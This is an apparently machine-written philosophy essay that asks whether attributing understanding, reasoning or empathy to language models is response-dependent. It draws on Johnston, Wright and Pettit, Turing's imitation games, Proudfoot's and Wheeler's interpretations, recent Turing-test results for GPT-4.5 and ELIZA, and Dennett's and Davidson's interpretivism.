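# Are Attributions of Understanding to Language Models Response-Dependent?

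## What it means for a property to depend on observers' responses

A property is response-dependent when the responses of certain observers, in certain conditions, determine which things have it. Colours and tastes are the standard examples. Many philosophers hold that whether a thing is red depends on how it looks to people with normal sight in good light, but hardly anyone holds that whether it weighs 100 grams depends on how heavy it feels. Since large language models became able to converse fluently, people have described them with words once reserved for humans and some animals, such as "understands", "reasons" and "empathizes", and they disagree sharply about whether the words fit. The disagreement is partly about the machines and partly about the words, including whether "understands" works more like "red" or more like "weighs 100 grams".

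Suppose a student asks a model why the Moon always shows the same face to the Earth. The model replies that the Moon turns on its axis exactly once per orbit, and that tides raised by the Earth's gravity slowed it to that rate long ago. The student then asks what would happen if the Moon did not turn at all, and the model correctly answers that people on Earth would see every side of it over a month. Two teachers read the transcript. One says that the model clearly understands the topic, because it answered a question that many pupils get wrong. The other says that it understands nothing and has only produced the sort of text that people who understand would produce. They agree on what the transcript says, and they might still disagree about the model after an engineer had told them everything known about the program, which raises the question of what would make one of them right.

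The two teachers disagree about a language model, which, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, is an artificial neural network made of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Engineers train it on enormous amounts of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In the usual design, the transformer, an attention mechanism combines information from across the text, so that the model's encoding of "it" can draw on the noun that "it" stands for. To write, the model picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Further training on sample replies, and on people's rankings of replies, turns the model into a chatbot. This description doesn't settle the teachers' disagreement. Millière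 and Buckner warn against inferring that a system only predicts tokens because engineers trained it to do so, a mistake they call the redescription fallacy. They also observe that researchers bring unstated assumptions about meaning and mind to such disputes, and that these assumptions determine which evidence they count as relevant.

### The schema, for red and for tasty

The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989. Crispin Wright and Philip Pettit worked out their own versions of the idea at about the same time. The common starting point is a sentence of one form, which Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, gives for any property F:

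*x is F if and only if observers O would judge x to be F in conditions C.*

F is response-dependent only if some suitable choice of O and C makes this sentence true a priori, meaning that anyone who grasps the concept can know it is true without investigating. "Judge" is used loosely in the schema to cover sensations and feelings as well as considered opinions. When the response is a judgement in the strict sense, such as "this system understands", philosophers use the narrower term "judgement-dependent".

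For red, Wright's choice of O and C is fairly ordinary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, he requires a surface in full view, fairly still and not too far off, in the light found outdoors "at noon on a cloudy summer's day". The observer must have normal eyesight, pay attention, know which object is in question and possess the concept of the colour. Possessing the concept does not give the answer away, since a person can know what red is without knowing the colour of a neighbour's door. On this view, if such an observer judges a tomato to be red under these conditions, that settles whether it is red.

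Shape contrasts with response-dependent properties. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, considers the claim that a thing is square if and only if it would look square to statistically normal people when it is well lit and in plain view. The claim may be true, but nobody could know it without empirical evidence, because it depends on how reliably human eyes detect sides and corners. Lecture notes on Wright's work, *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, & self-knowledge*, explain that this matters because anyone who can conceive of the best-placed judges being wrong already thinks of the facts as fixed independently of the judges.

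F appears on both sides of the schema, so nobody should read the schema as a definition. Byrne, in *Interpretivism* (1998), treats this circularity as harmless in judgement-dependent accounts, which do not try to reduce the concept to anything simpler. Yates, however, doubts that anyone could know a circular sentence of this kind a priori. For red, one can avoid the circularity by replacing "judges x to be red" with a description of the visual sensation, but understanding has no obvious corresponding sensation.

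"Tasty" fits the schema less neatly than "red". One might take O to be people with a working nose and palate, and C to include moderate hunger and no toothpaste in the last hour. People who meet all these conditions still disagree about coriander and blue cheese. A natural repair is to include the observers in the property, so that food is tasty for some population and not simply tasty. Yates reports that the philosopher Peter Railton sees "bitter" and "sweet" this way: people readily grant that what is bitter to one taster may be sweet to another. People can still be wrong about the relativized property. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, compares it to being nutritious. Wood is nutritious for termites but not for humans, so a human who thinks it is nutritious for humans is mistaken and will starve if they rely on it for food.

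Curry thinks that colour needs similar treatment, and the evidence complicates the use of red as a simple example. In the 2010s a photograph of a striped dress spread across the internet because about 60 per cent of people saw the stripes as white and gold and about 30 per cent saw them as blue and black. Nearly everyone sees the dress itself as blue and black in ordinary daylight, but people still perceive slightly different shades, and measuring the light that the cloth reflects does not establish whose shade is the true one.

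If "understands" works like "red" on the textbook account, at least one of the two teachers is mistaken. If it works like "tasty", each may be right relative to a different population of judges, and they may have no real disagreement.

### What judges contribute

People who say that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" may mean any of three things. One is the trivial claim that somebody makes every judgement. A teacher who says that a model understands has training and a point of view, and so does an astronomer who says that the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. We cannot infer from this what makes either statement true.

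Another claim is about evidence. Physics examiners have read thousands of explanations and have some skill in telling a pupil who has grasped a topic from one who has memorized a paragraph. If fifty of them judged that the model understood why the Moon keeps one face towards the Earth, that would be a reason to believe it, just as a dermatologist's opinion is a reason to believe that a mole is harmless. But whether the mole is harmless does not depend on what the dermatologist thinks, and a biopsy can show that the opinion is wrong.

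Response-dependence theorists make the much stronger constitutive claim that the responses of the right judges settle the fact, so that no independent test, such as a biopsy, could check those responses even in principle. Plato's *Euthyphro* contains the classic statement of the difference. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Socrates holds that the gods love these acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro holds that the acts are pious because the gods love them. Both men accept the same "if and only if", so the schema by itself cannot show which side explains the other. Wright therefore adds conditions that a concept must meet before anyone may read the schema in Euthyphro's direction. Byrne is more cautious and sees no obvious reason to treat either side as more basic.

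A practical way to tell the evidential claim from the constitutive one is to ask whether all the best-placed judges could be wrong together. They could all be wrong about an object's shape, and measuring it with a ruler would reveal the error. Someone might think that a thousand careful and fair-minded people could talk with a language model for a year, agree that it understands, and still be mistaken. That person does not regard understanding as response-dependent, at least not in the sense for which red is the standard example.

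### Which judges, and when they can be wrong

The constitutive claim becomes trivial if the judges and conditions are defined by their suitability for recognizing understanding. Anyone can know without investigation that a model understands if and only if people who are good at recognizing understanding would say so in conditions suited to recognizing it. But this does not show that understanding is response-dependent, because a parallel sentence is true of squares. In Yates's version, a thing is square if and only if it would look square to people who can identify shapes by sight, in conditions conducive to identifying them, and this does not make being square response-dependent. Wright calls such formulas "whatever-it-takes" specifications and bans them. Byrne gives the general reason, which is that if "our best opinion" just means the true opinion, every concept comes out as judgement-dependent.

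A defender of an observer-based account has to describe the ideal observer, whose responses are supposed to settle the matter, and the favourable conditions, in which those responses count. Neither description can use the notion of getting it right. "Adults fluent in the language, with no stake in the outcome, after ten hours of free conversation" meets this requirement, but it may still be a poor specification. A reader who can imagine ten hours of conversation misleading such adults has a reason to doubt it.

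An account that meets this demand need not be relativist. A colour-blind shopper who calls a green jersey brown is wrong, and so is a driver who misjudges a car's colour under orange street lamps, because neither is the specified observer in the specified conditions. Byrne makes the same point with a judgement-dependent account of moral goodness, on which the judgement of an idealized impartial human being determines what is good. On that account, a person from a very different society who disagrees with this observer is mistaken. Similarly, a user who decides after two messages that a chatbot understands everything could be wrong, and so could a critic who decides that it understands nothing without having read any of its output.

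A harder worry is that the facts would change whenever people's habits of judging changed. Yates discusses a case in which surgeons rewire everyone's vision overnight so that red things look green and green things look red. Under the simple schema, grass is red the next morning, although nothing about grass has changed. The usual remedy is to specify "actual normal observers", where "actual" refers to the sort of people who now use the concept, with their present eyes. Grass is then still green after the surgery and merely looks red.

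Yates does not share the intuition about colours that motivates this remedy, and Railton rejects the remedy for moral values. For judgements about language models, it also requires choosing a date, because people's expectations of talking machines are changing quickly. A conversation that would have astonished the public in 2019 is unremarkable now. If "people as they actually are" means people in 2019, the verdict on a given model may differ from the one that people in 2026 would reach. The remedy keeps the facts steady once someone has chosen the observers, but nothing in the schema favours either year.

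### Two models: red and water

Response-dependence theorists also disagree about how far observers' responses determine whether something has the property. Wheeler, who takes Alan Turing to have held a response-dependent view of intelligence, distinguishes two models. On the transparency model, having the property just is producing the response in the right observers under the right conditions. For example, being red just is looking red to normally sighted people in normal light. Scientists can find out which surfaces look red in those conditions and why, but they could not discover that something which reliably looks red in those conditions is another colour.

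On the reference-fixing model, responses pick out samples, and the hidden nature that the samples share determines what has the property. Wheeler's example is water. People used their impressions of something wet, colourless and tasteless to attach a word to whatever caused those impressions. Chemists later found that this was H2O, and from then on chemical composition determined what counted as water. Responses and the property can therefore fail to match in two ways. A small pool of H2O in Siberia that never struck anyone as watery would still be water. A substance could also, like fool's gold, produce all the right impressions but have the wrong composition.

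Pettit, who did the most to develop the reference-fixing model, applies it to red as well. In *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005), he suggests that "red" may name a physical property of surfaces, such as a particular profile of reflected light, because that property elicits the appearances speakers rely on when they learn the word. He counts it as an advantage that people can then still say that a thing looks red because it is red. On Johnston's account, where redness is a disposition to look red, that explanation may be empty, since it amounts to saying that the tomato looks red because it is disposed to look red. Johnston himself pressed this objection, and concluded that few ordinary concepts are dispositional. Pettit and Peter Menzies replied that the objection confuses two questions: why a thing has a disposition, and what triggered it on a given occasion. The same difficulty arises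 for minds, since a teacher who says "I could tell that she understood because she did understand" takes herself to be giving an explanation.

The reference-fixing model may not count as a form of response-dependence. Wheeler concedes that the schema probably stops being a priori once mismatches are possible. Pettit thinks a restricted version survives, provided that speakers identify favourable conditions by their own practice of discounting appearances on which they disagree. Yates says that a theory like Pettit's is not response-dependence in the traditional sense. The doubt seems right, since on this model judges pick out candidate cases, but something other than their responses determines whether those cases have the property.

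The two models have different implications for the Moon transcript. Under the transparency model, if the right judges would say that the language model understands, then it does. An engineer who examines its internals can learn how it produces that impression but cannot refute it. Under the reference-fixing model, the judges' verdict is provisional. Wheeler proposes that the hidden nature of intelligence would be a pattern of computation, which very different materials could carry out, so being made of silicon would not by itself rule out intelligence. If the pattern turned out to be missing, people would withdraw the word, as they did with fool's gold. The outcome also depends heavily on which samples fix the reference. If they are all human beings, the shared nature might be something that no language model has, but if they include fluent machines from the start, it will have to be something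 broader.

### The rivals

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, which consists of its causes, its interactions with other states and its effects. The belief that it is raining is whatever state typically arises from seeing or hearing rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads a person to take an umbrella. The view became popular partly because it allows thinkers to be made of different materials. Wheeler mentions the Martians of introductory philosophy courses, who have minds but not human brains. A functionalist about understanding would ask what the model can do with its account of the Moon, such as whether it can predict what happens when two bodies of similar size orbit each other, and whether it detects a false premise in a question. On this view, a model with the right states and abilities understands, regardless of what any observer thinks.

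A mechanistic account also requires that a capacity such as understanding have internal workings of a particular kind. Millière and Buckner adopt a definition from philosophy of science, on which a mechanism is an organized system of components whose activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. Researchers look for mechanisms in language models by causal intervention, which means changing a model's internal activity to see whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is good evidence that the model had been using that information. The mechanistic theorist wants similar findings about understanding, because a system can give good answers without the right internal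 workings. The extreme case is the lookup-table machine, or Blockhead, an imagined machine that converses well only because every reply was stored in advance. Real language models differ from Blockhead because, although they memorize some passages, they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The border between mechanistic accounts and functionalism is not sharp, since a role described in enough internal detail begins to look like a mechanism, and Wheeler's pattern of computation could count as either.

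Both rivals distinguish performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. Millière and Buckner stress that a language model can pass without the competence, because the test questions were in its training data, or fail despite having it, because of an unrelated obstacle. The transparency model allows a more limited version of the distinction. On this view, the judges may have responded in poor conditions, or might have changed their minds in better ones, but there is no ability behind their responses for the test to miss.

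### Understanding, reasoning and empathy

Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts relate to each other, well enough to explain it and to say what would happen if something were different. Reasoning means drawing conclusions from claims that support them. Empathy means recognizing another person's feelings and responding to them, and in some uses of the word it also requires sharing them.

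An observer-based account could be right about one of reasoning, empathy and understanding and wrong about the others, since, as Yates points out, response-dependence is a thesis about particular domains and must be argued for separately in each. Reasoning looks like the least promising case. A gap in a proof is there even if every reader misses it, though whether a system that prints a valid proof has itself reasoned is a further question. Empathy has a recipient, and whether that person feels heard is arguably part of what makes the exchange go well. Understanding falls somewhere between the two. The Moon answers are correct or incorrect regardless of who reads them, but the two teachers disagree about whether giving correct answers shows that the system understands.

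## Turing's proposal that intelligence depends partly on the judge

Alan Turing suggested that judgements of machine intelligence depend partly on the judge in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory that was first published in 1968. This was some forty years before Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent". In the report's last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on its properties. When we can explain and predict what it does, or see little plan behind it, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people can therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them has worked out the rules it follows. Turing did not distinguish intelligence from thinking in these discussions, and most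 of his commentators don't either.

Taken literally, the passage makes a psychological claim about what leads people to regard a thing as intelligent. Someone who believes that intelligence consists entirely of brain processes could accept it. The passage expresses a response-dependent view only if "regard" means "rightly regard". Wheeler reads it that way and thinks the reading is reasonable in context. Much of the dispute about Turing is over whether adding "rightly" is justified.

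### Three versions of the game

The same section of the 1948 report describes what Turing called "a little experiment". He had devised rules for playing chess but had no computer to run them, so a person followed them with pencil and paper, an arrangement he called a paper machine. The experiment needs two rather poor chess players, A and C, and an operator, B, who works the paper machine. C plays from another room against either A or the paper machine, and "may find it quite difficult to tell" which. Turing added that he had done an experiment of this kind, in a less ideal form. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) suggests that chess suits the machine because formal rules and the need to search through possible moves make human and machine behaviour comparable.

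In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing famously replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game of conversation. A man and a woman sit out of sight and give written answers to an interrogator's questions, which can be about almost anything. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. In the second game, a computer takes the man's part, a person of either sex takes the woman's, and the interrogator tries to identify the computer. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often in this game as in the first.

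In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, Turing described a third version, with a jury in place of the single interrogator. The jurors should not be experts on machines, and the machine passes if it convinces a considerable proportion of them that it is human. They question one hidden party at a time, sometimes a person and sometimes a machine. The 1950 game is the only one of the three in which the judge compares a person and a machine side by side.

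### Proudfoot's criterion

In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that commentators have misunderstood the game because they almost always overlook the 1948 passage. Most read Turing as a behaviourist who thinks a machine is intelligent if it behaves as an intelligent being would. But the game measures how often the interrogator makes a mistake, which would be a poor way to measure behaviour because the interrogator might be gullible. Nor would a behaviourist have any reason to hide the contestants and ask one of them to deceive. Proudfoot (2022) remarks in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* that it would be simpler to give the computer a set of cognitive tasks.

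The philosopher James Moor interpreted the test differently, taking a pass as good evidence that the machine has inner processes like those of a thinking person. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, responds by citing an exchange from the 1952 broadcast. The mathematician Max Newman, Turing's colleague at Manchester, said that as he understood the test, nobody was allowed "to go behind the scenes and criticise the method". Proudfoot reports that Turing agreed, while Wheeler reports only that Turing did not object.

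On Proudfoot's own reading, "emotional concept" is Turing's name for a response-dependent concept, and the game specifies the observers and the conditions. For a computer x, the criterion is:

*x is intelligent if, in the actual world, x appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.*

"Unrestricted" means the interrogator may raise almost any topic, which makes the game much harder for a machine than chess. According to a footnote in Proudfoot's original 2013 statement, which Wheeler quotes, the computer must fool the interrogator at least as often as the man does in the game where he imitates a woman in order to pass.

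The criterion has "if" where the usual schema has "if and only if", because passing the test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. Turing accepted in 1950 that an intelligent machine might fail because it thought quite differently from a person, or because it did arithmetic too quickly to pass as one.

The interrogator must be average, which Proudfoot takes to exclude experts on machines. The reason, which goes back to the 1948 passage, is that someone who can trace how a program reached its answer stops being impressed. Turing said in 1952 that such a person sees only "unimaginative donkey-work". By contrast, a physicist who knows which wavelengths a tomato reflects still sees it as red, so nobody needs to bar physicists from judging colours. If learning how a machine works removes the impression of intelligence, a defender of the criterion has to explain why the less informed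 response is the one that counts.

The three-player design is meant to keep irrelevant influences out of the interrogator's response. Hiding the machine prevents the interrogator from marking it down for what Turing called an "inability to shine in beauty competitions". Including a human rival counters anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that lack them. Turing had experienced this tendency himself and wrote that playing against a paper machine felt like playing against something alive. An interrogator inclined to see minds everywhere will do so with both contestants, so the bias should cancel out over many games. A single-contestant test is also open to the opposite bias. Wheeler notes that judges who meet contestants one at a time regularly mistake people for machines, presumably because they are anxious not to be fooled. These are good reasons to prefer the 1950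 game, although Turing's 1948 and 1952 versions lack the side-by-side comparison.

The phrase "in the actual world" rules out the lookup-table machine, which answers from stored replies. Newman remarked in 1952 that it would take about an hour to write a routine to analyse every possible game of chess, but that the Manchester computer would need thousands of millions of years to run it. Turing replied that time was the real technical difficulty. A table of all possible conversations faces the same obstacle. The philosopher Ned Block, who made this kind of machine a famous objection to the test, concedes that the number of stored strings would be "too vast to exist". No such machine can take part in an actual game, so none can meet the criterion. This protects the criterion from the counterexample but doesn't explain what is wrong with the machine. People who deny that a lookup table is intelligent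 usually object to how it works, and their objection would still apply if storage were unlimited.

Proudfoot finds further support in Turing's treatment of free will. Ada Lovelace had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, could not originate anything. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He granted that his surprise meant nothing when he had been careless in working out what to expect. But if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it, as a teacher would say of a pupil. Proudfoot concludes that the observer's surprise is part of what makes the action free. This parallels the imitation game, but Turing's words also fit a more modest view, on which a teacher's surprise is evidence that the machine has learned something for itself.

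### The expert who withholds the attribution

Wheeler agrees with Proudfoot that Turing's view was response-dependent but thinks she attributes the wrong version of response-dependence to him. Proudfoot holds that no fact about a machine's inner computation could establish that it is intelligent. This is true on the transparency model but false on the reference-fixing model, where a hidden pattern of computation ultimately determines whether the machine is intelligent. Proudfoot has called it anachronistic to ask which model Turing had in mind, but Wheeler argues that her own position commits her to the transparency model.

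Wheeler's main argument concerns an AI expert who can predict roughly what a machine will do and therefore refuses to call it intelligent. Wheeler thinks Turing would regard the expert as mistaken, as he regarded people who refused on religious grounds. On the transparency model, the only explanation is that the expert is not the average interrogator, so the expert's response doesn't count. In Wheeler's deliberately unkind summary, the expert is wrong simply for disagreeing with a novice. The reference-fixing model explains the mistake better. On this model, the machine has the pattern of computation that intelligence consists in, and a person can know a lot about programs and still be wrong about what that pattern is. This account also avoids the apparent circularity of defining intelligence by the judgements of intelligent beings.

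This is a more attractive account of intelligence, but the evidence that Turing held it is weak. In the 1948 passage he says that someone who has found out the rules will not consider the machine intelligent. He does not say that this person is wrong, and Wheeler has to infer it from Turing's impatience with prejudiced objectors. Newman's rule against going behind the scenes also fits badly with a view on which what is found there could overturn the verdict. Wheeler's best textual evidence is the sentence in which Turing gives the properties of the object as much weight as the judge's state of mind, since on the transparency model those properties matter only through the responses they produce. Turing probably never chose between the two models.

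### Prejudice or public opinion

Some scholars think that Turing had no response-dependent view of intelligence. Peter Millican (2021), whom Proudfoot discusses, wrote that Turing's section on intelligence as an emotional concept is about overcoming prejudice. On his reading, Turing noticed that our assumptions influence our judgements of intelligence and wanted us to guard against this. In a doctoral thesis on Turing's views, Gonçalves (2020) similarly interprets "emotional" as a criticism of people who had decided in advance that machines could never think.

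There is more support than Proudfoot allows for reading Turing's "emotional" as "irrational". Earlier in the 1948 report, as Wheeler describes, Turing dismisses some objections to machine intelligence as "purely emotional", then says that one cannot ignore them entirely because the idea of intelligence is itself "emotional rather than mathematical". It is natural to read the word in the same sense both times. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, argues that he used it in several senses: for response-dependent concepts, for irrational objections, and jokingly for the "pleasure" and "pain" signals used to train a simple machine. A better reply is that Turing's explanation of an emotional concept mentions training as well as state of mind. A person who has learned the rules of a machine has gained knowledge, which it would be odd to call a prejudice. Proudfoot also points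 out that Turing would hardly have built his test around whether the interrogator imagines intelligence in a machine if he thought that doing so was just an error to guard against.

Millican's fallback argument is that Turing was sometimes careless. He cites Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, who said the 1950 paper was meant more as propaganda than as a serious contribution to philosophy. Proudfoot replies that the crucial passage comes from the 1948 report, which Turing wrote for the laboratory's executive committee and had no reason to write as propaganda.

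Gonçalves also objects to the criterion itself, arguing that if intelligence depends on subjective responses, the concept gives engineers no guidance, and they would do best to build machines that simply deceive. Proudfoot answers that engineers need a test that shows when they have succeeded, even if it doesn't tell them how, and that they can make the test harder in stages, for instance by replacing a child contestant with an adult. A judgement can also count as objective when it is free of personal bias, which the design of the game is supposed to remove. Proudfoot sees no reason to expect that a machine built only to deceive would do better than others, but the recent experiments cast some doubt on that last claim.

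Shlomo Danziger's 2018 reading is closer to Proudfoot's. He takes Turing to hold that a machine is intelligent if society comes to see it as potentially intelligent. Success in the imitation game would eventually cause people to see a machine that way, but it does not itself make the machine intelligent. Danziger can appeal to Turing's prediction that by the end of the twentieth century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

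Proudfoot objects that Turing called it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a survey such as a Gallup poll, and that he had a low opinion of popular views about machines. Turing also observed that when a machine succeeds at something, people tend to say that it isn't really thinking, so he can hardly have relied on the game to change their minds. Most importantly, he called the game a criterion for thinking, which it would not be if society's opinion decided whether a machine thinks. These objections are strong, and they separate two kinds of observer-based account. Danziger's depends on what people in general come to believe, whereas Proudfoot's depends on how certain people respond in a controlled setting, whatever the public thinks.

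### GPT-4.5 and ELIZA play the game

For most of the time since 1950, the criterion had no practical consequences because no machine came close to passing. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen changed this with a series of three-party tests, released in 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. As Dolan (2026) describes in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, a judge chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 University of California San Diego undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. A later replication gave 205 new participants fifteen minutes.

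Before each conversation, the researchers gave the language model one of two prompts, or sets of written instructions. The bare prompt contained little more than a statement that the model was taking part in a Turing test. The persona prompt instructed it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included an older language model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

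| Conversation | System | Prompt | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% |
| 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 | bare | 36% |
| 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% |
| 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B | bare | 38% |
| 5 minutes | GPT-4o | comparison system | 21% |
| 5 minutes | ELIZA | none (fixed rules) | 23% |
| 15 minutes | GPT-5 | persona | 59% |
| 15 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% |
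| 15 minutes | ELIZA | none (fixed rules) | 17% |

Since each judge chose between two candidates, a machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly higher, so judges picked it more often than the real person. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, from UC San Diego, reports that LLaMa's 56 per cent was statistically indistinguishable from the human result. A Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), extended the finding to a language with far fewer speakers. Thirty-six people completed a game in which they questioned a person and a model in writing and said which was the person, and the model passed.

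Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if judges chose it as the human at least as often as they chose the person. Turing compared the machine's success rate with how often a man succeeds in passing for a woman, which could be well below half the time. If men fool the interrogator in 30 per cent of games, GPT-4.5 would pass even with the bare prompt, at 36 per cent. If men succeed in 45 per cent, it would pass only with the persona prompt. With the bare prompt, GPT-4.5 fails by Jones and Bergen's standard, but they did not measure how often men succeed, so their results don't settle whether it fails by Turing's.

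Turing predicted that around the year 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. People often treat this as another pass mark he set, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was a prediction and not part of his criterion. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both meet the 70 per cent mark without a persona, and ELIZA does not.

Results also depend on who the judges are. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier test in which judges talked to one party at a time. They took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7 per cent of games with its best prompt, against 66 per cent for actual humans and 22 per cent for ELIZA. Judges who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting them, so excluding experts makes the game easier for the machine. The average person is also becoming less of a novice. Turing's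 average interrogator of 1950 had never talked to a machine, whereas 83 per cent of the people who registered for the Finnish experiment used language models at least monthly.

### One model under two prompts

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model's weights. This does not make Proudfoot's criterion contradictory, because the criterion gives only a sufficient condition for intelligence. If GPT-4.5 meets the pass mark with the persona, it is intelligent by that criterion, and its poor result with the bare prompt is not evidence either way. But it is unclear whether the criterion applies to the model alone or to the model together with its prompt.

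On the transparency model, the prompt can be treated as part of the object or as part of the viewing conditions. If it is part of the object, adding the persona makes the system intelligent, just as painting a white door red makes the door red. It is hard to believe that an instruction to be introverted and use slang could do that. If the prompt is part of the conditions, adding the persona is like switching on a lamp. The model was then intelligent all along, and the judges who met it under the bare prompt saw it in bad light. This is more plausible, but it requires some reason to think that the persona is good light and not a red bulb that makes white things look red. Choosing the persona because it produces passes would be one of the "whatever-it-takes" specifications that Wright bans.

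The case is easier to explain on the reference-fixing model. If the hidden nature of intelligence is a lasting feature of the trained network, GPT-4.5 has it under both prompts or under neither. Either the bare prompt concealed real intelligence, or the persona produced something that only resembled it, as fool's gold resembles gold. But a prompt changes the network's computation during a conversation, so someone could hold that the relevant pattern appears only when the persona is present. They would have to show this by examining the network, because the judges' choices cannot establish it.

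The judges' criteria make fool's gold a serious possibility. Dolan reports that they tended to identify a participant as human if it made small typing errors, wrote informally or didn't know about a topic. Judges in the 2023 test also based their decisions mainly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Gonçalves's worry about deception seems more plausible now than it did in 2022, because instructions to play a part determined whether a model lost to the human or beat them. But deception alone was not enough, since ELIZA relies on little else and did badly.

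The results also expose a weak step in Proudfoot's criterion, which requires that the machine appear intelligent, whereas the judges decide which party is human. Wheeler takes meeting the pass mark to be what "appears intelligent" means in the game. This assumption was reasonable in 1950, when hardly anyone would have expected a machine to hold a conversation, but it is a poor one now that a judge may find both parties intelligent and pick the one who makes spelling mistakes as the human. If being taken for the human were the same as appearing intelligent, ELIZA would have appeared about as intelligent as GPT-4o. A defender could drop the guessing game and ask judges directly whether the machine is intelligent, but would lose the comparison with a hidden person that was supposed to control anthropomorphism.

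## Interpretivism: having a mind as being interpretable as having one

Byrne sees no obvious reason why Turing's machine had to pass for a human being, since it should be enough to convince the interrogator that the machine thinks. Without that requirement, the criterion is that a thing thinks if a suitable judge with suitable information would conclude that it does. Interpretivists extend this idea to particular mental states, such as the belief that it is raining, and add that the right judge would not miss any of them. On their view, to have a mental state is to be aptly interpretable as having it.

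Byrne attributes this view to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett started from the problem of predicting what a chess computer will do. Such machines are too complicated for predictions based on their physical make-up or design to be much use in practice. It works better to treat the computer as an intelligent opponent that thinks, for instance, that it ought to get its queen out early. Dennett called this the intentional stance. *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (DeVita 2026) quotes his procedure, which is to assume that the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. In the 1979 paper "True Believers", Dennett claimed that to be a believer is just to be "a system whose behaviour is reliably predictable via the intentional strategy". Davidson similarly held that all there is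 to learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is what "a fully informed interpreter could know".

Byrne puts the view in the form of the schema for response-dependence, with an attribution of belief as the response:

*x believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to x.*

A "suitably informed" interpreter may know anything relevant, including facts about x's internal workings, but she cannot already know what x believes, or the claim would be trivial. For example, if people would stop attributing beliefs to someone after learning that the person was a hollow shell controlled from Mars, then the interpreter may know whether x is such a shell. So interpretivism need not be behaviourism, although neither Dennett nor Davidson thought that the interpreter had to look inside x's head.

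Dennett and Davidson imagined different interpreters. Dennett's uses the ordinary methods by which people work out what someone believes, but she never misapplies them or loses concentration. Davidson's is like a scientist in a completely unfamiliar land, whose evidence consists of facts like "this person made certain sounds while it was raining." Byrne argues that neither interpreter could discover everything that people believe, but his formula still shows what the observer is supposed to contribute.

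That contribution separates interpretivists from David Lewis, who also used an imaginary interpreter. Lewis described the task of working out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man named Karl, but his real question was "how do the facts determine these facts?" rather than how anyone could find them out. His interpreter makes this question vivid, and he could drop her without changing the answer, whereas Dennett and Davidson, as Byrne reads them, need theirs. Byrne illustrates the difference with an implausible theory on which believing that snow is white is the same as being disposed to produce the string "snow is white". One could add an interpreter who knows this equivalence and reads off people's beliefs, but what they believe would not depend on her, so the theory is not a version of interpretivism.

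One attraction of keeping the interpreter is that we can argue, without reducing beliefs to brain states, that people cannot differ in belief unless they or their surroundings differ physically. She would surely interpret two physically identical people in identical surroundings the same way. If her judgements settle what people believe, those two people must have the same beliefs.

### Coffee, crocuses and Curry's argument

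Byrne could find no clear argument for interpretivism in Dennett or Davidson. Curry supplies one, modelled on an argument about colour. Curry favours the view that perceived colour is a relation between a surface and a perceiver, rather than the surface's reflectance, which is the percentage of light it reflects at each wavelength. Reflectance is the physical property most closely associated with colour, but surfaces with different reflectances can look exactly alike to one person in one light, and there is no principled way to choose one of them as the surface that really has the colour. A single reflectance can also go with several colours, since a crocus that looks purple to people probably looks yellowish to a bee. Physicists may still call reflectance "colour", but they are then using the word for something other than perceived colour.

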